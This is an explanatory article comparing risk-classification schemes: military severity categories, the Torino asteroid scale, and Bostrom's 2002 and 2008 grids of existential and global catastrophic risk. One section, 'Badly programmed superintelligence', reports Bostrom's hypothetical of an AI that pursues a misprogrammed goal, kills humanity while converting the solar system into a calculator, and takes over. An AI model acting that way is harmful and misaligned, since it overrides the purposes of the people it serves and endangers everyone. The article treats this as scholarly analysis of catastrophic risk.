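# Grids of scope and severity for classifying global catastrophic and existential risks

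## What a risk grid is and what came before 2002

A risk grid is a table that sorts possible harms by two or more features. Between 2002 and 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, published three such grids, one of them with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. They classify harms, from small personal misfortunes to human extinction, by how many people are affected and how badly. One corner contains existential risks, which threaten the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Researchers who study nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence have used this vocabulary ever since. AI companies and legislators now use words like "catastrophic" in policies and laws, sometimes with a different meaning.

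Military engineers had been sorting dangers into labelled levels since 1969, and astronomers adopted a scale for asteroids three years before Bostrom published the first grid. Both groups included probability in their ratings. Bostrom left it out of his cells, and most of the grids' distinctive features follow from that choice.

### The basic terms

In ordinary speech, "risk" can mean a danger, the chance of it, or the amount at stake. Safety engineers use the word more narrowly. The US Department of Defense's safety standard for military equipment, *MIL-STD-882E*, defines risk as a combination of the severity of a mishap and the probability that it will occur. A loose roof tile could kill a passer-by, so the severity is high, but the probability is low because someone would have to be underneath when it fell.

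An air force that has flown the same engine for twenty years knows roughly how often it fails. No such record exists for the end of the world, so *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) uses "probability" to mean the best current subjective estimate of how likely the bad outcome is. For example, some people worried at the time that the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because, given what people knew then, there was some chance of disaster.

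The harm itself has two parts. Scope is the number of people a harm affects, from one person to all future generations. Severity, which Bostrom called "intensity" in 2002, is how badly it hurts those people. A mild fever that spreads to ten million people has wide scope and low severity, while a car crash that kills the driver has narrow scope and high severity. Engineers often use "severity" for the whole size of the harm, including money, which matters when comparing their tables with Bostrom's. Here, "seriousness" means the overall gravity of a risk, taking scope, severity and probability together.

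Most of these tables use ordinal scales, which give the order of their levels but not the distance between them. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, a short piece on the psychologist whose classification of scales became standard, uses the hardness of minerals as its example. A geologist can tell which of two minerals is harder because the harder one scratches the softer, but the ranks do not show by how much they differ. On the Celsius scale, by contrast, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. "Minor, major, catastrophic" is an ordinal scale, so numbering the words 1, 2 and 3 does not make a catastrophic harm three times as large as a minor one.

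### Two kinds of table

A risk matrix crosses levels of probability with levels of severity and gives each combination a rating. Here are the four corners of the matrix in the 2012 edition of the military standard, leaving out an extra row for hazards that engineers have eliminated altogether:

| | Catastrophic | Negligible |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | High | Medium |
| **Improbable** | Medium | Low |

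The purpose is to decide which risks need attention, and from whom. The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000) gives an example with an earlier version of the matrix. In it, a program manager can accept a "medium" risk, but a "high" one must go to the executive in charge of acquisitions. The ratings also trade probability against severity, so a catastrophe that will almost certainly never happen gets the same "medium" rating as a trivial harm that happens frequently. Critics of risk matrices dispute whether such trade-offs make sense.

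A scope-and-severity grid looks much the same on the page. These four cells use examples from Bostrom's 2002 paper:

| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| **Local** | A recession in one country | Genocide |

Victims of an endurable harm can recover from it or find ways to cope. A terminal harm kills them, or cripples them permanently in a way that drastically reduces their chance of living the life they want. The two axes describe the harm but not its probability, which Bostrom treats as a third dimension. This can be pictured as a column on each cell, taller where the event is more likely.

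If car theft became half as common, it would stay in the same cell of the grid, because a stolen car would still be a personal, endurable harm. Only the column above that cell would shrink. In a risk matrix, the same change could move car theft to a lower row and change its rating. A matrix cell therefore contains a judgement about priority, which a grid cell cannot provide on its own because a danger in the worst corner of the grid could have a probability of one in ten or one in a billion.

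The matrix leaves out most of what scope covers in the grid. In the military standard, a single death is enough for the top severity category, so a thousand deaths go in the same category.

### The military's four severity categories

MIL-STD-882 is the US military's standard for system safety, the practice of finding and controlling hazards over the whole life of a weapon, vehicle or piece of software. McAllister and Turner, in *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, trace its ancestry to a 1962 document on ballistic missiles. The first edition under the present number came out in July 1969 and had hazard levels but no matrix. A 1977 revision reversed the order of the hazard levels and added probability levels. The standard first combined the two scales in a matrix in 1984.

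The four categories had their current names by 1977. In the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A* (1977), a catastrophic hazard may cause death or the loss of the system. A critical hazard may cause severe injury, severe occupational illness or major damage to the system, and a marginal one may cause minor injury, minor occupational illness or minor damage to the system. A negligible hazard causes none of these. The definitions did not mention money, and neither did the table in the January 1993 edition, *MIL-STD-882C*, which added environmental damage. The standard added dollar figures in February 2000.

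| Edition | Harm that counts as catastrophic | Financial loss that counts as catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| 882A, 1977 | Death or system loss | None stated |
| 882C, 1993 | Death, system loss or severe environmental damage | None stated |
| 882D, 2000 | Death, permanent total disability, or irreversible severe environmental damage that breaks the law | More than $1 million |
| 882E, 2012 | Death, permanent total disability, or irreversible significant environmental impact | $10 million or more |

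Any one of these results is sufficient. A mishap that hurts nobody but destroys a $10 million radar is catastrophic under the 2012 edition. (AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates this edition 27 September 2023, which is the date of its first amendment.) Two harms in the same category need not be equally bad, so the standard does not imply that the Pentagon values a life at $10 million. The top category has no upper limit, so a loss of $10 billion would also fall there.

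The dollar figures also show how little one can infer from the labels about the gaps between categories. In 2000 the negligible category began at a loss of $2,000, marginal at $10,000, critical at $200,000 and catastrophic at $1 million, so the threshold rose fivefold, twentyfold and then fivefold. In 2012 the boundaries became $100,000, $1 million and $10 million, a tenfold rise at each step, but the four labels and their order stayed the same. In 2000 the Department of Defense advised programs to set their own dollar values according to the size of the system.

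The editions also changed which outcome an analyst should rate, though less visibly. In 1977, severity meant the worst potential consequences of a hazard. By 1993 it meant the worst credible mishap, and in 2000 the "most reasonable credible mishap". A fall on a wet deck usually causes bruises, occasionally a broken hip and very rarely death, so an analyst could rate the same deck marginal or catastrophic, depending on which outcome they pick. The severity rating therefore includes some judgement about likelihood before the analyst uses the probability scale.

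The probability levels are unevenly spaced. In the 2000 edition, "frequent" means a chance above one in ten over the life of an item. The next two boundaries are one in a hundred and one in a thousand, but the one after that is one in a million, below which a mishap is "improbable". McAllister, of the US Air Force, and Turner, of the defence company Raytheon, explain that there were not enough levels to go down by a factor of ten each time. The one-in-a-million figure came from munitions work, where so low a probability seemed out of reach. According to their slide on the origin of the numbers, a committee chose them.

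This standard uses "catastrophic" for events that are very small on Bostrom's grid. The death of one mechanic qualifies, which in his 2002 terms is a personal, terminal harm. The severity table counts victims only in the critical category, which includes injuries or illnesses that may put at least three people in hospital. The 2000 edition lets analysts also consider the number of people exposed, but it gives them no scale for doing so. This is reasonable enough for a program office, which wants to prevent accidents with its own equipment and has little use for a category covering the deaths of whole populations.

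### The Torino Scale

Astronomers needed a way to tell the public how worried to be about a newly discovered asteroid while its orbit was still uncertain. Such an asteroid may have a small calculated chance of hitting the Earth, which usually goes to zero as further observations pin down the orbit. According to Rayl (2005), the planetary scientist Richard Binzel began thinking about an alert system in the early 1990s. The International Astronomical Union adopted the result, the Torino Scale, in 1999.

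The scale runs from 0 to 10, and the level depends on the chance of an impact and the energy it would release. That energy rises steeply with the asteroid's size. An asteroid as big as a basketball court could release as much energy as a one-megaton nuclear bomb, and one a kilometre wide would release tens of thousands of times more, according to The Planetary Society's *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)*.

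On NASA's *Torino Scale* page, level 0 covers objects with effectively no chance of hitting Earth, and objects so small that they burn up in the atmosphere even if they are certain to arrive. Level 1 is a routine discovery that calls for no public concern. The descriptions mention destruction from level 3 up. An object with at least a 1% chance of collision is level 3 if it could devastate a locality and level 4 if it could devastate a region. Levels 5 to 7 are for more threatening encounters that remain uncertain, and levels 8 to 10 are for certain collisions with local, regional and global effects, respectively. The time to impact affects the advice but not the level. At level 6, for example, government planning may be warranted if the encounter is less than three decades away.

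The Torino Scale in effect reduces a risk matrix to a single sequence of numbers. Regional devastation appears at 4, 5 and 9, and global catastrophe at 6, 7 and 10, depending on the probability of impact. An impact that is certain to happen and would flatten one locality therefore rates an 8, while an "unprecedented but still uncertain threat of a global catastrophe" rates a 7. That order may be right for deciding whom to evacuate this week, but a reader who sees only the two numbers could easily conclude that the 8 would do more damage.

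Unlike the military categories, the Torino levels rise with the extent of the harm. Local, regional and global are steps in scope, measured by territory instead of by the number of people affected. The scale does not make the distinction that matters most to Bostrom, between an impact that humanity survives in ruins and one that nobody survives. Both could be a 10, the highest level, which is a certain collision that may threaten "the future of civilization as we know it". Bostrom put the size of body needed for human extinction at probably more than one kilometre across, and more likely between three and ten.

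There is no evidence that the grids were based on either system. The 2002 paper's 104 references include neither MIL-STD-882 nor the Torino Scale. For general advice on classifying risks, Bostrom cites a 2000 paper by M. Granger Morgan on categorising risks before ranking them.

### Human extinction before the grids

The idea that extinction deserves separate treatment predates 2002. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, credit artists and writers of speculative fiction with the first accounts of human extinction from natural causes; more scientists took up the concern during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Among philosophers, Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that killing everyone would be far worse than killing nearly everyone, and John Leslie later wrote a book on the subject, *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction*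 (1996). Neither drew a grid. Bostrom does not list Parfit in the references of his 2002 paper, but he thanks Leslie for comments and refers readers to the first two chapters of Leslie's book for ways humanity might die out and to the fourth for the ethics of extinction.

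## Bostrom's 2002 grid of six kinds of risk

Bostrom published his first grid in March 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. It has three levels of scope and two of severity, and one of its six cells contains only an X.

| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| **Global** | Thinning of the ozone layer | X (existential risk) |
| **Local** | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| **Personal** | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

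In the journal, Bostrom had simply "Death" in the bottom right-hand cell. The version on his website has the car crash.

On the scope axis, a personal risk threatens one person, while a global risk affects the whole of humankind "and our successors", so the global row already extends into the future. The local row covers everything in between and has no numerical limits, so a flood in one village and a famine across half a continent would both count as local.

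Severity has only two levels, and the line between them is easy to misread.

### Terminal does not mean fatal

For a single person, Bostrom's examples of a terminal outcome are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. The prison sentence belongs in the right-hand column, even if the prisoner lives to ninety, because it irreversibly takes away most of their chance of living the life they wanted. For a whole people, the examples are genocide and permanent enslavement.

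A disaster's death toll therefore does not determine its column. A plague that killed half of humanity would be global and endurable, in the same cell as the thinning of the ozone layer, if the survivors rebuilt everything within two centuries. An infection that killed nobody but left every living person, and every child born afterwards, with severe brain damage would be global and terminal.

The plague also reveals a mismatch between how Bostrom defines severity and how he applies it. Severity is supposed to measure what happens to each individual in the group, and for half the individuals in this example the outcome was about as bad as it could be. In practice, Bostrom looks at whether the group as a whole can recover. He deals with the mismatch by letting one event occupy several cells, so a war may be endurable for humankind and terminal for many of the people and persecuted minorities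 alive when it begins. Anyone using the grid has to decide whose risk they are classifying before they can place it.

The X marks risks that are both global and terminal. Bostrom defines these as risks whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition was new. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) say that earlier writers had concentrated on extinction and the collapse of civilisation, usually one scenario at a time. They trace the study of existential risk as a unified field to Bostrom's paper and call its definition perhaps the most canonical so far.

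### The hard cases

Bostrom warns that endurable risks can still be terrible. He classes a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Duration matters to the classification because he counts a global "dark age" as endurable only if it passes, and he lists a permanent repressive world government among the existential disasters. People living under such a Reich might therefore be unable to tell whether it was an endurable or an existential disaster.

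Climate change can also be either endurable or existential. Moderate warming is endurable, but runaway warming, in which each rise in temperature causes a further one until the Earth resembles Venus, at about 450°C, is existential. To place a cause on the grid, one has to specify its outcome.

Nuclear war is harder to classify. Bostrom argues that an all-out war between the United States and Russia is an existential risk because nobody can be sure that it would not kill everyone. Its effects on the climate were poorly understood, and future arsenals might be larger than those of the Cold War. Even if some people survived the first years, civilisation could collapse, and a stone-age population might be no better protected against extinction than any other animal species.

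Bostrom does not count a smaller nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, as an existential risk, because he thinks it would not permanently destroy or thwart humankind's potential. It might be a local, terminal risk for the cities under attack.

Later research casts some doubt on that exclusion. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, describes a disagreement between modelling teams. One estimates that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, mostly through crop failure and famine, while another expects less soot and milder consequences. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) includes a regional exchange of 150 warheads among its scenarios but does not give an outcome for any of them. It is also uncertain how many warheads would detonate, what would burn, how high the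 smoke would rise and how food markets would react.

Even two billion deaths would leave most of humanity alive, and the war would still be endurable if the survivors could rebuild. But if a large war is an existential risk merely because its outcome might be terminal, the same test seems to include the smaller one, though at a much lower probability.

The first detonation of an atomic bomb is the clearest application of that test. Some of the scientists had wondered whether the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. In fact, the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it. Bostrom still calls the detonation the first man-made existential risk. He argues that people have to make decisions with the knowledge they have, so some subjective probability of disaster is enough.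 A better calculation can therefore move a danger out of the X cell without any change in the physical world.

Bostrom does not say how much probability is needed. Taken literally, "some" would include almost any large hazard, because the worst outcome can rarely be ruled out. Yet he leaves supervolcanoes, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts off his list of ways to go extinct because they seem too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. He does include particle accelerator accidents, which seem impossible under current physical theories, mainly because physicists keep discovering strange phenomena and one might be dangerous. A judgement about probability therefore helps decide what goes in the global terminal corner, even though probability is not one of the grid's two axes.

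### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes. He took the names from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper", and from the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman.

| Class | What happens | An example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Bang** | Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate | A terrorist creates a deadly virus with a long incubation period |
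| **Crunch** | Human life continues, but humanity can never develop into posthumanity | Civilisation collapses, and the survivors lack the easily mined coal and oil they would need to rebuild it |
| **Shriek** | Some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable | One uploaded mind becomes vastly more intelligent than everyone else and takes over |
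| **Whimper** | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value | Evolution favours minds that spend nothing on the activities we care about |

"Posthumanity" means a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater mental and physical capacities and much longer lives. An upload is a mind transferred from a brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's processes. Both ideas come from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. As Beard and Torres point out, the four classes sort disasters by outcome, and in all of them humanity fails to reach a stable, technologically mature state. They think this early work had limited appeal because it depended on transhumanist values, which most people do not share.

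The dependence is clearest in the crunches. One of them is "technological arrest", in which the transition to a posthuman world proves so difficult that humanity never makes it. This need not kill anyone, and people could go on living much as they did in 2002 for as long as the planet allowed, but the definition would still count it as an existential disaster. A reader who sees no great loss in remaining human has little reason to put that outcome in the same cell as extinction. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs and advised against letting them dominate anyone's thinking.

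Identifying a shriek also requires deciding what is desirable. If a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive, Bostrom argues, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a shriek. Almost all of those people would have died by then, barring a breakthrough in extending life or wide use of cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival. He leaves open whether to accept the premise. He notes that calling something a bang also involves a value judgement, namely that being alive is not worse than never existing.

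Bostrom gives his most elaborate argument for the evolutionary whimper, an eleven-step chain in the appendix that he offers as a "suggestive narrative" rather than a proof. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve far faster than humans. The activities that help them multiply might not be the ones we value. Minds that spent part of their resources on "hobbies" would grow more slowly than minds that spent everything on productive work or expansion.

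If property rights were almost perfectly enforced, the hobbyists would keep what they owned but make up a shrinking share of the whole, which might or might not be bad enough to count as a whimper. Otherwise, more efficient competitors could drive them to extinction. A tax on the non-hobbyists would help only if every society imposed it, because any society that refused would outgrow the others. Bostrom concludes that avoiding this outcome may require a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. He thinks that choices made fairly soon could make the decline inevitable, even though it might take a very long time.

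Bostrom's subjective opinion is that it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster, across all four classes, below 25%. He does not specify a time period for this figure or calculate it from estimates for the separate risks.

### Badly programmed superintelligence

Bostrom tried to list the eleven bangs in rough order of probability, though he meant the order as a starting point for discussion. Artificial intelligence is fourth, under the heading "Badly programmed superintelligence". The first three are the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. An engineered virus is fifth, natural disease ninth and an asteroid or comet impact tenth.

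Bostrom writes that the people who build the first superintelligent machine might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind, if its intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so. In his example, the programmers wrongly promote a subgoal to a "supergoal". They ask the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The machine need not be hostile to anyone, because the fault is that its programming doesn't rank the human purpose of solving the problem above the solution. Bostrom thought the version familiar from the mass media, a conventional war between humans and robots of roughly human intelligence, was extremely unlikely.

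The same danger appears again among the shrieks, as a flawed superintelligence that takes over and carries out its faulty goals. In a footnote on crunches, Bostrom also considers a machine that merely holds humanity back forever. He would class this as a shriek if the machine were advanced enough to count as a form of posthumanity itself.

That footnote complicates the calculator example. A machine that has rebuilt the solar system is intelligent and originated on Earth, so on a literal reading "Earth-originating intelligent life" has not died out, and the disaster may not be a bang. It would still be existential if the machine realised almost nothing of what the future could have contained. But the definition does not count human extinction as sufficient by itself, so if the successors were valuable enough, human extinction might fall outside the X cell.

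Bostrom argued for developing superintelligence early, because he thought that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and that it could help with other risks. For instance, it might shorten the dangerous period between inventing destructive nanobots and inventing a defence against them.

### Why these risks need a class of their own

Bostrom argues that people learned to deal with danger from things that happened many times, such as attacks by animals and hostile tribes, poisonous food, car accidents, epidemics and wars. His examples include the Black Death, smallpox, Chernobyl and both world wars. He writes that these were tragic for the people they struck, but that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Critics have since criticized him for this phrase.

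Bostrom supports the remark by claiming that such disasters did not determine the long-term fate of the species and did not significantly affect the total amount of human suffering or happiness. The first claim is plausible, since humanity recovered from all of them. The second is much harder to accept for the world wars, unless the total covers a very long stretch of history and probably the future as well. Beard and Torres connect the remark to the hope of a future with astronomical numbers of enhanced people, which would make almost any past event look small.

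The main argument for treating existential risks as a separate class is that societies cannot manage them by trial and error, as they usually do with other hazards. After a plane crash, investigators find the faulty part and airlines replace it in the rest of the fleet. This works because most people survive to learn from the accident. Nobody would survive an extinction, so Bostrom says that humanity must anticipate new threats and act to prevent them before the first accident, accepting the expense and any moral sacrifices involved. The argument also covers disasters with survivors. People living under a permanent global tyranny might understand exactly how it came about but be unable to use that knowledge to end it.

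Bostrom acknowledges that some learning from experience is still possible. Small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the frequency of large ones, and the measures that contain ordinary epidemics would also reduce the risk from an extraordinary one. But he found no precedent on any scale for most of the serious existential risks.

His second reason is that neither biological evolution nor experience has prepared humanity to cope with such risks. Existing institutions, moral norms and security policies developed in response to other dangers, and fear is a poor guide because nobody has ever witnessed an existential disaster. Bostrom adds that reducing existential risk is a global public good. Everyone benefits whether or not they helped to pay for it, so markets will probably supply too little. Counting future generations makes the harm larger still, by an amount that depends on how heavily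 one discounts future benefits.

Bostrom derives from this a rule of thumb for prioritising such risks, maxipok, and a much more contentious view about the use of force. He imagines that a laboratory has developed advanced nanotechnology, that self-replicating weapons will be far easier to build than defences, and that some country refuses to regulate the technology. Bostrom thinks that if persuasion failed, other states would have a responsibility to intervene, by a pre-emptive strike if necessary. They could not wait for the danger to be demonstrated, because the demonstration might itself be an existential catastrophe. But without trial and error, those states would have only their forecast to rely on. In 1945 there was a subjective risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but no objective risk, and a government that went to war over such a danger would have killed people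 to prevent something that could not have happened.

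## The 2008 grid and the threshold for a global catastrophe

On the 2002 grid, a plague that killed half of humanity would have shared a cell with the thinning of the ozone layer. Bostrom left that cell unnamed because he was mainly interested in the one beside it, existential risks. Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) called disasters as large as the plague global catastrophes and put them on a larger grid. This grid appears in their introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book in which 25 authors cover dangers from super-eruptions to nuclear terrorism.

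Bostrom and Ćirković define a global catastrophic risk, loosely by their own account, as one that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". Pandemics, worldwide tyrannies, runaway scientific experiments and economic collapse could all qualify. They ask whether grouping such different dangers makes more sense than a book on "Gardening, Matrix Algebra, and the History of Byzantium", and answer that it does because the dangers have a lot in common. A large asteroid, a super-eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot and fine particles into the atmosphere and change the climate, and in many disasters much of the damage comes from the breakdown of social order afterwards. Comparing the dangers is also useful because money and attention are limited, and a precaution against one may make another worse.

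### The twelve cells

The new grid has four levels of scope and three of severity, which the editors still call intensity. The four cells in bold are those the editors shade as global catastrophic risks.

| | Imperceptible | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trans-generational** | Loss of one insect species | **Drastic loss of biodiversity** | **Human extinction** |
| **Global** | Global warming by 0.001°C | **Spanish flu pandemic** | **Ageing?** |
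| **Local** | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| **Personal** | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

Existential risks occupy the top right-hand cell. They are therefore a subset of global catastrophic risks, and human extinction counts as both.

The left-hand column is for harms that people barely notice. For example, a thousandth of a degree of warming affects everyone on Earth, but imperceptibly. None of the column's four cells is shaded, not even the one for harms that affect every future generation. *Rizici globalnih katastrofa* (2011), the Serbian edition of Bostrom and Ćirković's book, describes the example in that cell as the loss of a single species of insect.

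"Endurable" and "terminal" mean much the same as in 2002, though the editors now define both by their effect on quality of life.

The drastic loss of biodiversity is probably the least obvious example. It is endurable because people could go on living in a world with far fewer species, and trans-generational because their descendants would have to live in that world too. After the Permian–Triassic extinction eliminated more than 90% of species about 251 million years ago, biodiversity took more than five million years to recover. *Extinction of the human species* cites later research that gives some support to the label "endurable", a 2018 survey by Kareiva and Carranza, who argue that civilisation would survive unless something as unlikely as a 90% loss of biodiversity occurred. The book has no chapter on biodiversity loss, although the grid includes it. Reviewing the book for *Risk Analysis*,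 Baum calls this the most glaring omission among the risks.

Bostrom and Ćirković tentatively extend both axes. They add "cosmic" risks above the top row, which would destroy the potential for intelligent life far beyond Earth, and "hellish" risks to the right of "terminal", which would be worse than death.

As in 2002, probability would need a third axis. The editors use "severity" for scope, intensity and probability together, which is closer to "seriousness" as used above. They also count dangers that exist only because of what we don't know. For example, it may be rational to stay out of an empty cave if you cannot tell whether there is a lion inside. In 2002, Bostrom counted the first atomic test as a risk for the same reason.

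Very unlikely dangers therefore qualify as global catastrophic risks. The 2008 book covers supervolcanoes, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, all of which Bostrom had left off his 2002 list of ways humanity could go extinct. Baum counts supernovae and gamma-ray bursts among these risks even though they threaten the Earth less than once in a hundred million years.

### Why "Ageing?" has a question mark

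Ageing is the only example with a question mark, which Bostrom and Ćirković do not explain. Their definitions seem to support classifying ageing as both global and terminal, because it kills almost everyone who does not die of something else first.

But people have children before they die of ageing, so the population as a whole does not grow old and die, as Torres (2015) points out in *A New Typology of Risks*. He suspects that ageing led Bostrom to add the trans-generational row, which separates the death of every person now alive from the death of the species. His guess would explain why the example is there. Few other things fit the cell as well. A sudden disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to have children, so it would belong one row higher.

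The question mark might also be there because ageing is a condition of life that everybody already has, and it is odd to call something certain a risk. Another possible reason is that, without a cure, ageing will also kill every future generation. That seems to make it trans-generational, and a harm that is both trans-generational and terminal is existential. Most people would find it absurd to call ageing an existential risk, since humanity has had it for its entire history and has done reasonably well. A transhumanist might accept the label, because if a cure is possible and nobody ever finds it, people's lives will always be much shorter than they could have been.

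*Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster office and the International Science Council, attributes the inclusion of ageing to this transhumanist background and says it may be controversial. It also cites Jebari's argument that research into extending life might intensify catastrophic risks.

### What changed from 2002

The global row of the 2002 grid included future generations, so the existential cell was the global, terminal one. In the 2008 grid, "global" means a large part of the human population. Harm to all the generations that could come to exist has its own row above that, which now contains the existential cell.

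The new row separates temporary disasters from lasting ones. The Spanish flu of 1918 and a drastic loss of biodiversity are both endurable, but the flu ended, while the loss of biodiversity would still affect later generations. The older grid would have put both in the same cell. But the separation is incomplete because the definition of "terminal" still includes the word "permanently", and Torres objects that permanence now appears on both axes.

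The definition of existential risk also changed slightly. In 2002, it covered extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential, and in 2008 the second part became a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life "compared to what would otherwise have been possible". That comparison keeps most of the old meaning, although the new wording sounds closer to everyday experience. People who lived comfortably forever at the level of 2008 could still count as victims of an existential catastrophe if much better lives had been possible.

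The more influential change was the middle category. The 2002 paper had named only one class, existential risks, and everything else, from stolen cars to world wars, fell outside it. Under the 2008 grid, a disaster too small to threaten humanity's future could still belong to a recognised class of very large ones. Bostrom and Ćirković say they wanted a broader foundation for thinking about big risks than existential risk alone would provide. The new category may also have made the subject easier for different specialists to share, since an expert on pandemics can agree that another Spanish flu would be a global catastrophe without having any view on posthumanity.

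The grid does not show how much worse the existential cell is than its neighbours. The editors write that this depends on controversial questions about value, especially how much the lives of possible future people matter.

### Ten thousand deaths or ten million

A category needs a lower limit, and "serious damage" does not provide one. Bostrom and Ćirković give two pairs of figures instead:

| | Deaths | Economic loss | Their example |
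|---|---|---|---|
| **Not a global catastrophe** | 10,000 | $10 billion | A major earthquake |
| **A global catastrophe** | 10 million | $10 trillion | An influenza pandemic |

Either deaths or losses alone can be enough to make an event a global catastrophe. The upper figures are a thousand times the lower ones, and the editors leave the definition vague between them, as they did not think a precise cut-off was needed at that stage. The Serbian edition adds that, in the history of science, precise taxonomies tend to come at the end of research in a field, and that this field was only beginning.

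Both pairs of figures imply the same ratio, a million dollars per death. Bostrom and Ćirković do not comment on this, and it may simply result from choosing round numbers. They also give no base year for the dollars, so inflation slowly lowers the economic threshold. The death threshold has a similar problem over longer periods, since ten million people were about 0.15% of the world's population in 2008 but more than 0.5% in 1918.

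Many past events qualify even if one counts only those with more than 10 million deaths. The editors' list, which they call very partial, includes:

- the An Shi Rebellion in China (756–763) and the Taiping Rebellion (1851–1864)
- the Black Death in Europe and the Spanish flu
- the two world wars, the Nazi genocides and Stalinist totalitarianism
- the famines in British India and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward
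- the decimation of Native Americans by smallpox and other diseases after Europeans arrived

They add the Mongol conquests as probable and the Belgian Congo as a perhaps.

The list does not fit the grid well. Genocide is the grid's example of a local, terminal harm, and its cell is unshaded, yet the Nazi genocides are on the list of global catastrophes. The An Shi and Taiping rebellions were civil wars within China. Bostrom and Ćirković allow for a global catastrophe that leaves "some region of the world" unscathed, but a war within one empire leaves much more of the world unscathed than that. They seem to treat a death toll in the tens of millions as global wherever the victims lived. This is defensible, since scope is supposed to measure how many people a harm affects, but it means that classifying an event by its death toll can give a different result from placing it on the grid.

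The classification also depends on what counts as one event. The famines in British India were separate disasters over many years, and some would not reach the marker alone. The editors acknowledge that innumerable other cases could go on the list, depending on how one divides up misfortunes and chronic conditions.

Later writers have usually quoted only the upper figures and treated them as a minimum, although Bostrom and Ćirković meant them as a clear case and thought a cut-off unnecessary. Baum's review gives the definition as at least roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages, and *Extinction of the human species* also gives only the higher pair. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) reports the range but gives the economic part as $1 billion to $1 trillion, a tenth of the original figures.

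The difference affects how Covid-19 is classified. Sundaram and Mani put its deaths at 7 million, with upper estimates as high as 20 million. The lower figure falls in the range that the editors left vague, and the higher one is a global catastrophe. A reader who treats 10 million as the minimum would conclude that the lower figure rules Covid-19 out, at least on deaths, which Bostrom and Ćirković never said.

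### Counting by share of the population

Some researchers measure deaths as a share of the world population, which accounts for population growth. This idea is older than the 2008 grid. Baum and Barrett cite Atkinson's 1999 definition of a global catastrophe, which requires the deaths of at least a quarter of humanity.

The most common figure is lower. In a 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Sundaram and Mani consider this figure arbitrary too, and say that many researchers use it only as shorthand for the scale they have in mind. It is still 82 times Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 marker of 10 million deaths, since 10% of the 8.2 billion people now alive is 820 million.

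The 10% threshold excludes nearly every past event on Bostrom and Ćirković's list. They used the Spanish flu to illustrate a global catastrophe, but even the highest estimate of its death toll, 100 million, was only 5.4% of the population at the time, according to Sundaram and Mani. That is about half of what the 10% rule requires. Covid-19 falls much further short.

"Climate Endgame" (2022), a paper by Kemp and colleagues on the worst possible outcomes of climate change, uses more finely graded terms. According to Sundaram and Mani, the loss of 10% of humanity is "global decimation", which fits the original meaning of decimation, killing one in ten. A global catastrophe requires the loss of at least 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. Kemp and colleagues set the higher threshold so that "catastrophe" would mean something without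 historical precedent, since decimation might already have happened, for example in the Black Death.

Whether 25% separates unprecedented catastrophes from familiar ones depends on medieval mortality figures. Sundaram and Mani themselves give estimates that the Black Death killed more than half of the global population, which would put it well above the 25% threshold for deaths. That share looks much too high for the whole world and is closer to the usual estimates for Europe, but fourteenth-century population figures are too uncertain for the exact percentage to carry much weight.

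If the estimate of more than two billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan is right, such a war would be a global catastrophe by both the 2008 marker and the 10% rule. It would also come close to the 25% threshold or pass it. Under the less severe estimates, it might fall below one or both percentages.

Percentages also leave out harms other than death. A worldwide tyranny that killed 2% of humanity and oppressed the rest for two centuries would fail a test based only on deaths, although Bostrom and Ćirković include worldwide tyrannies among their candidate global catastrophes.

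### Thresholds without a number

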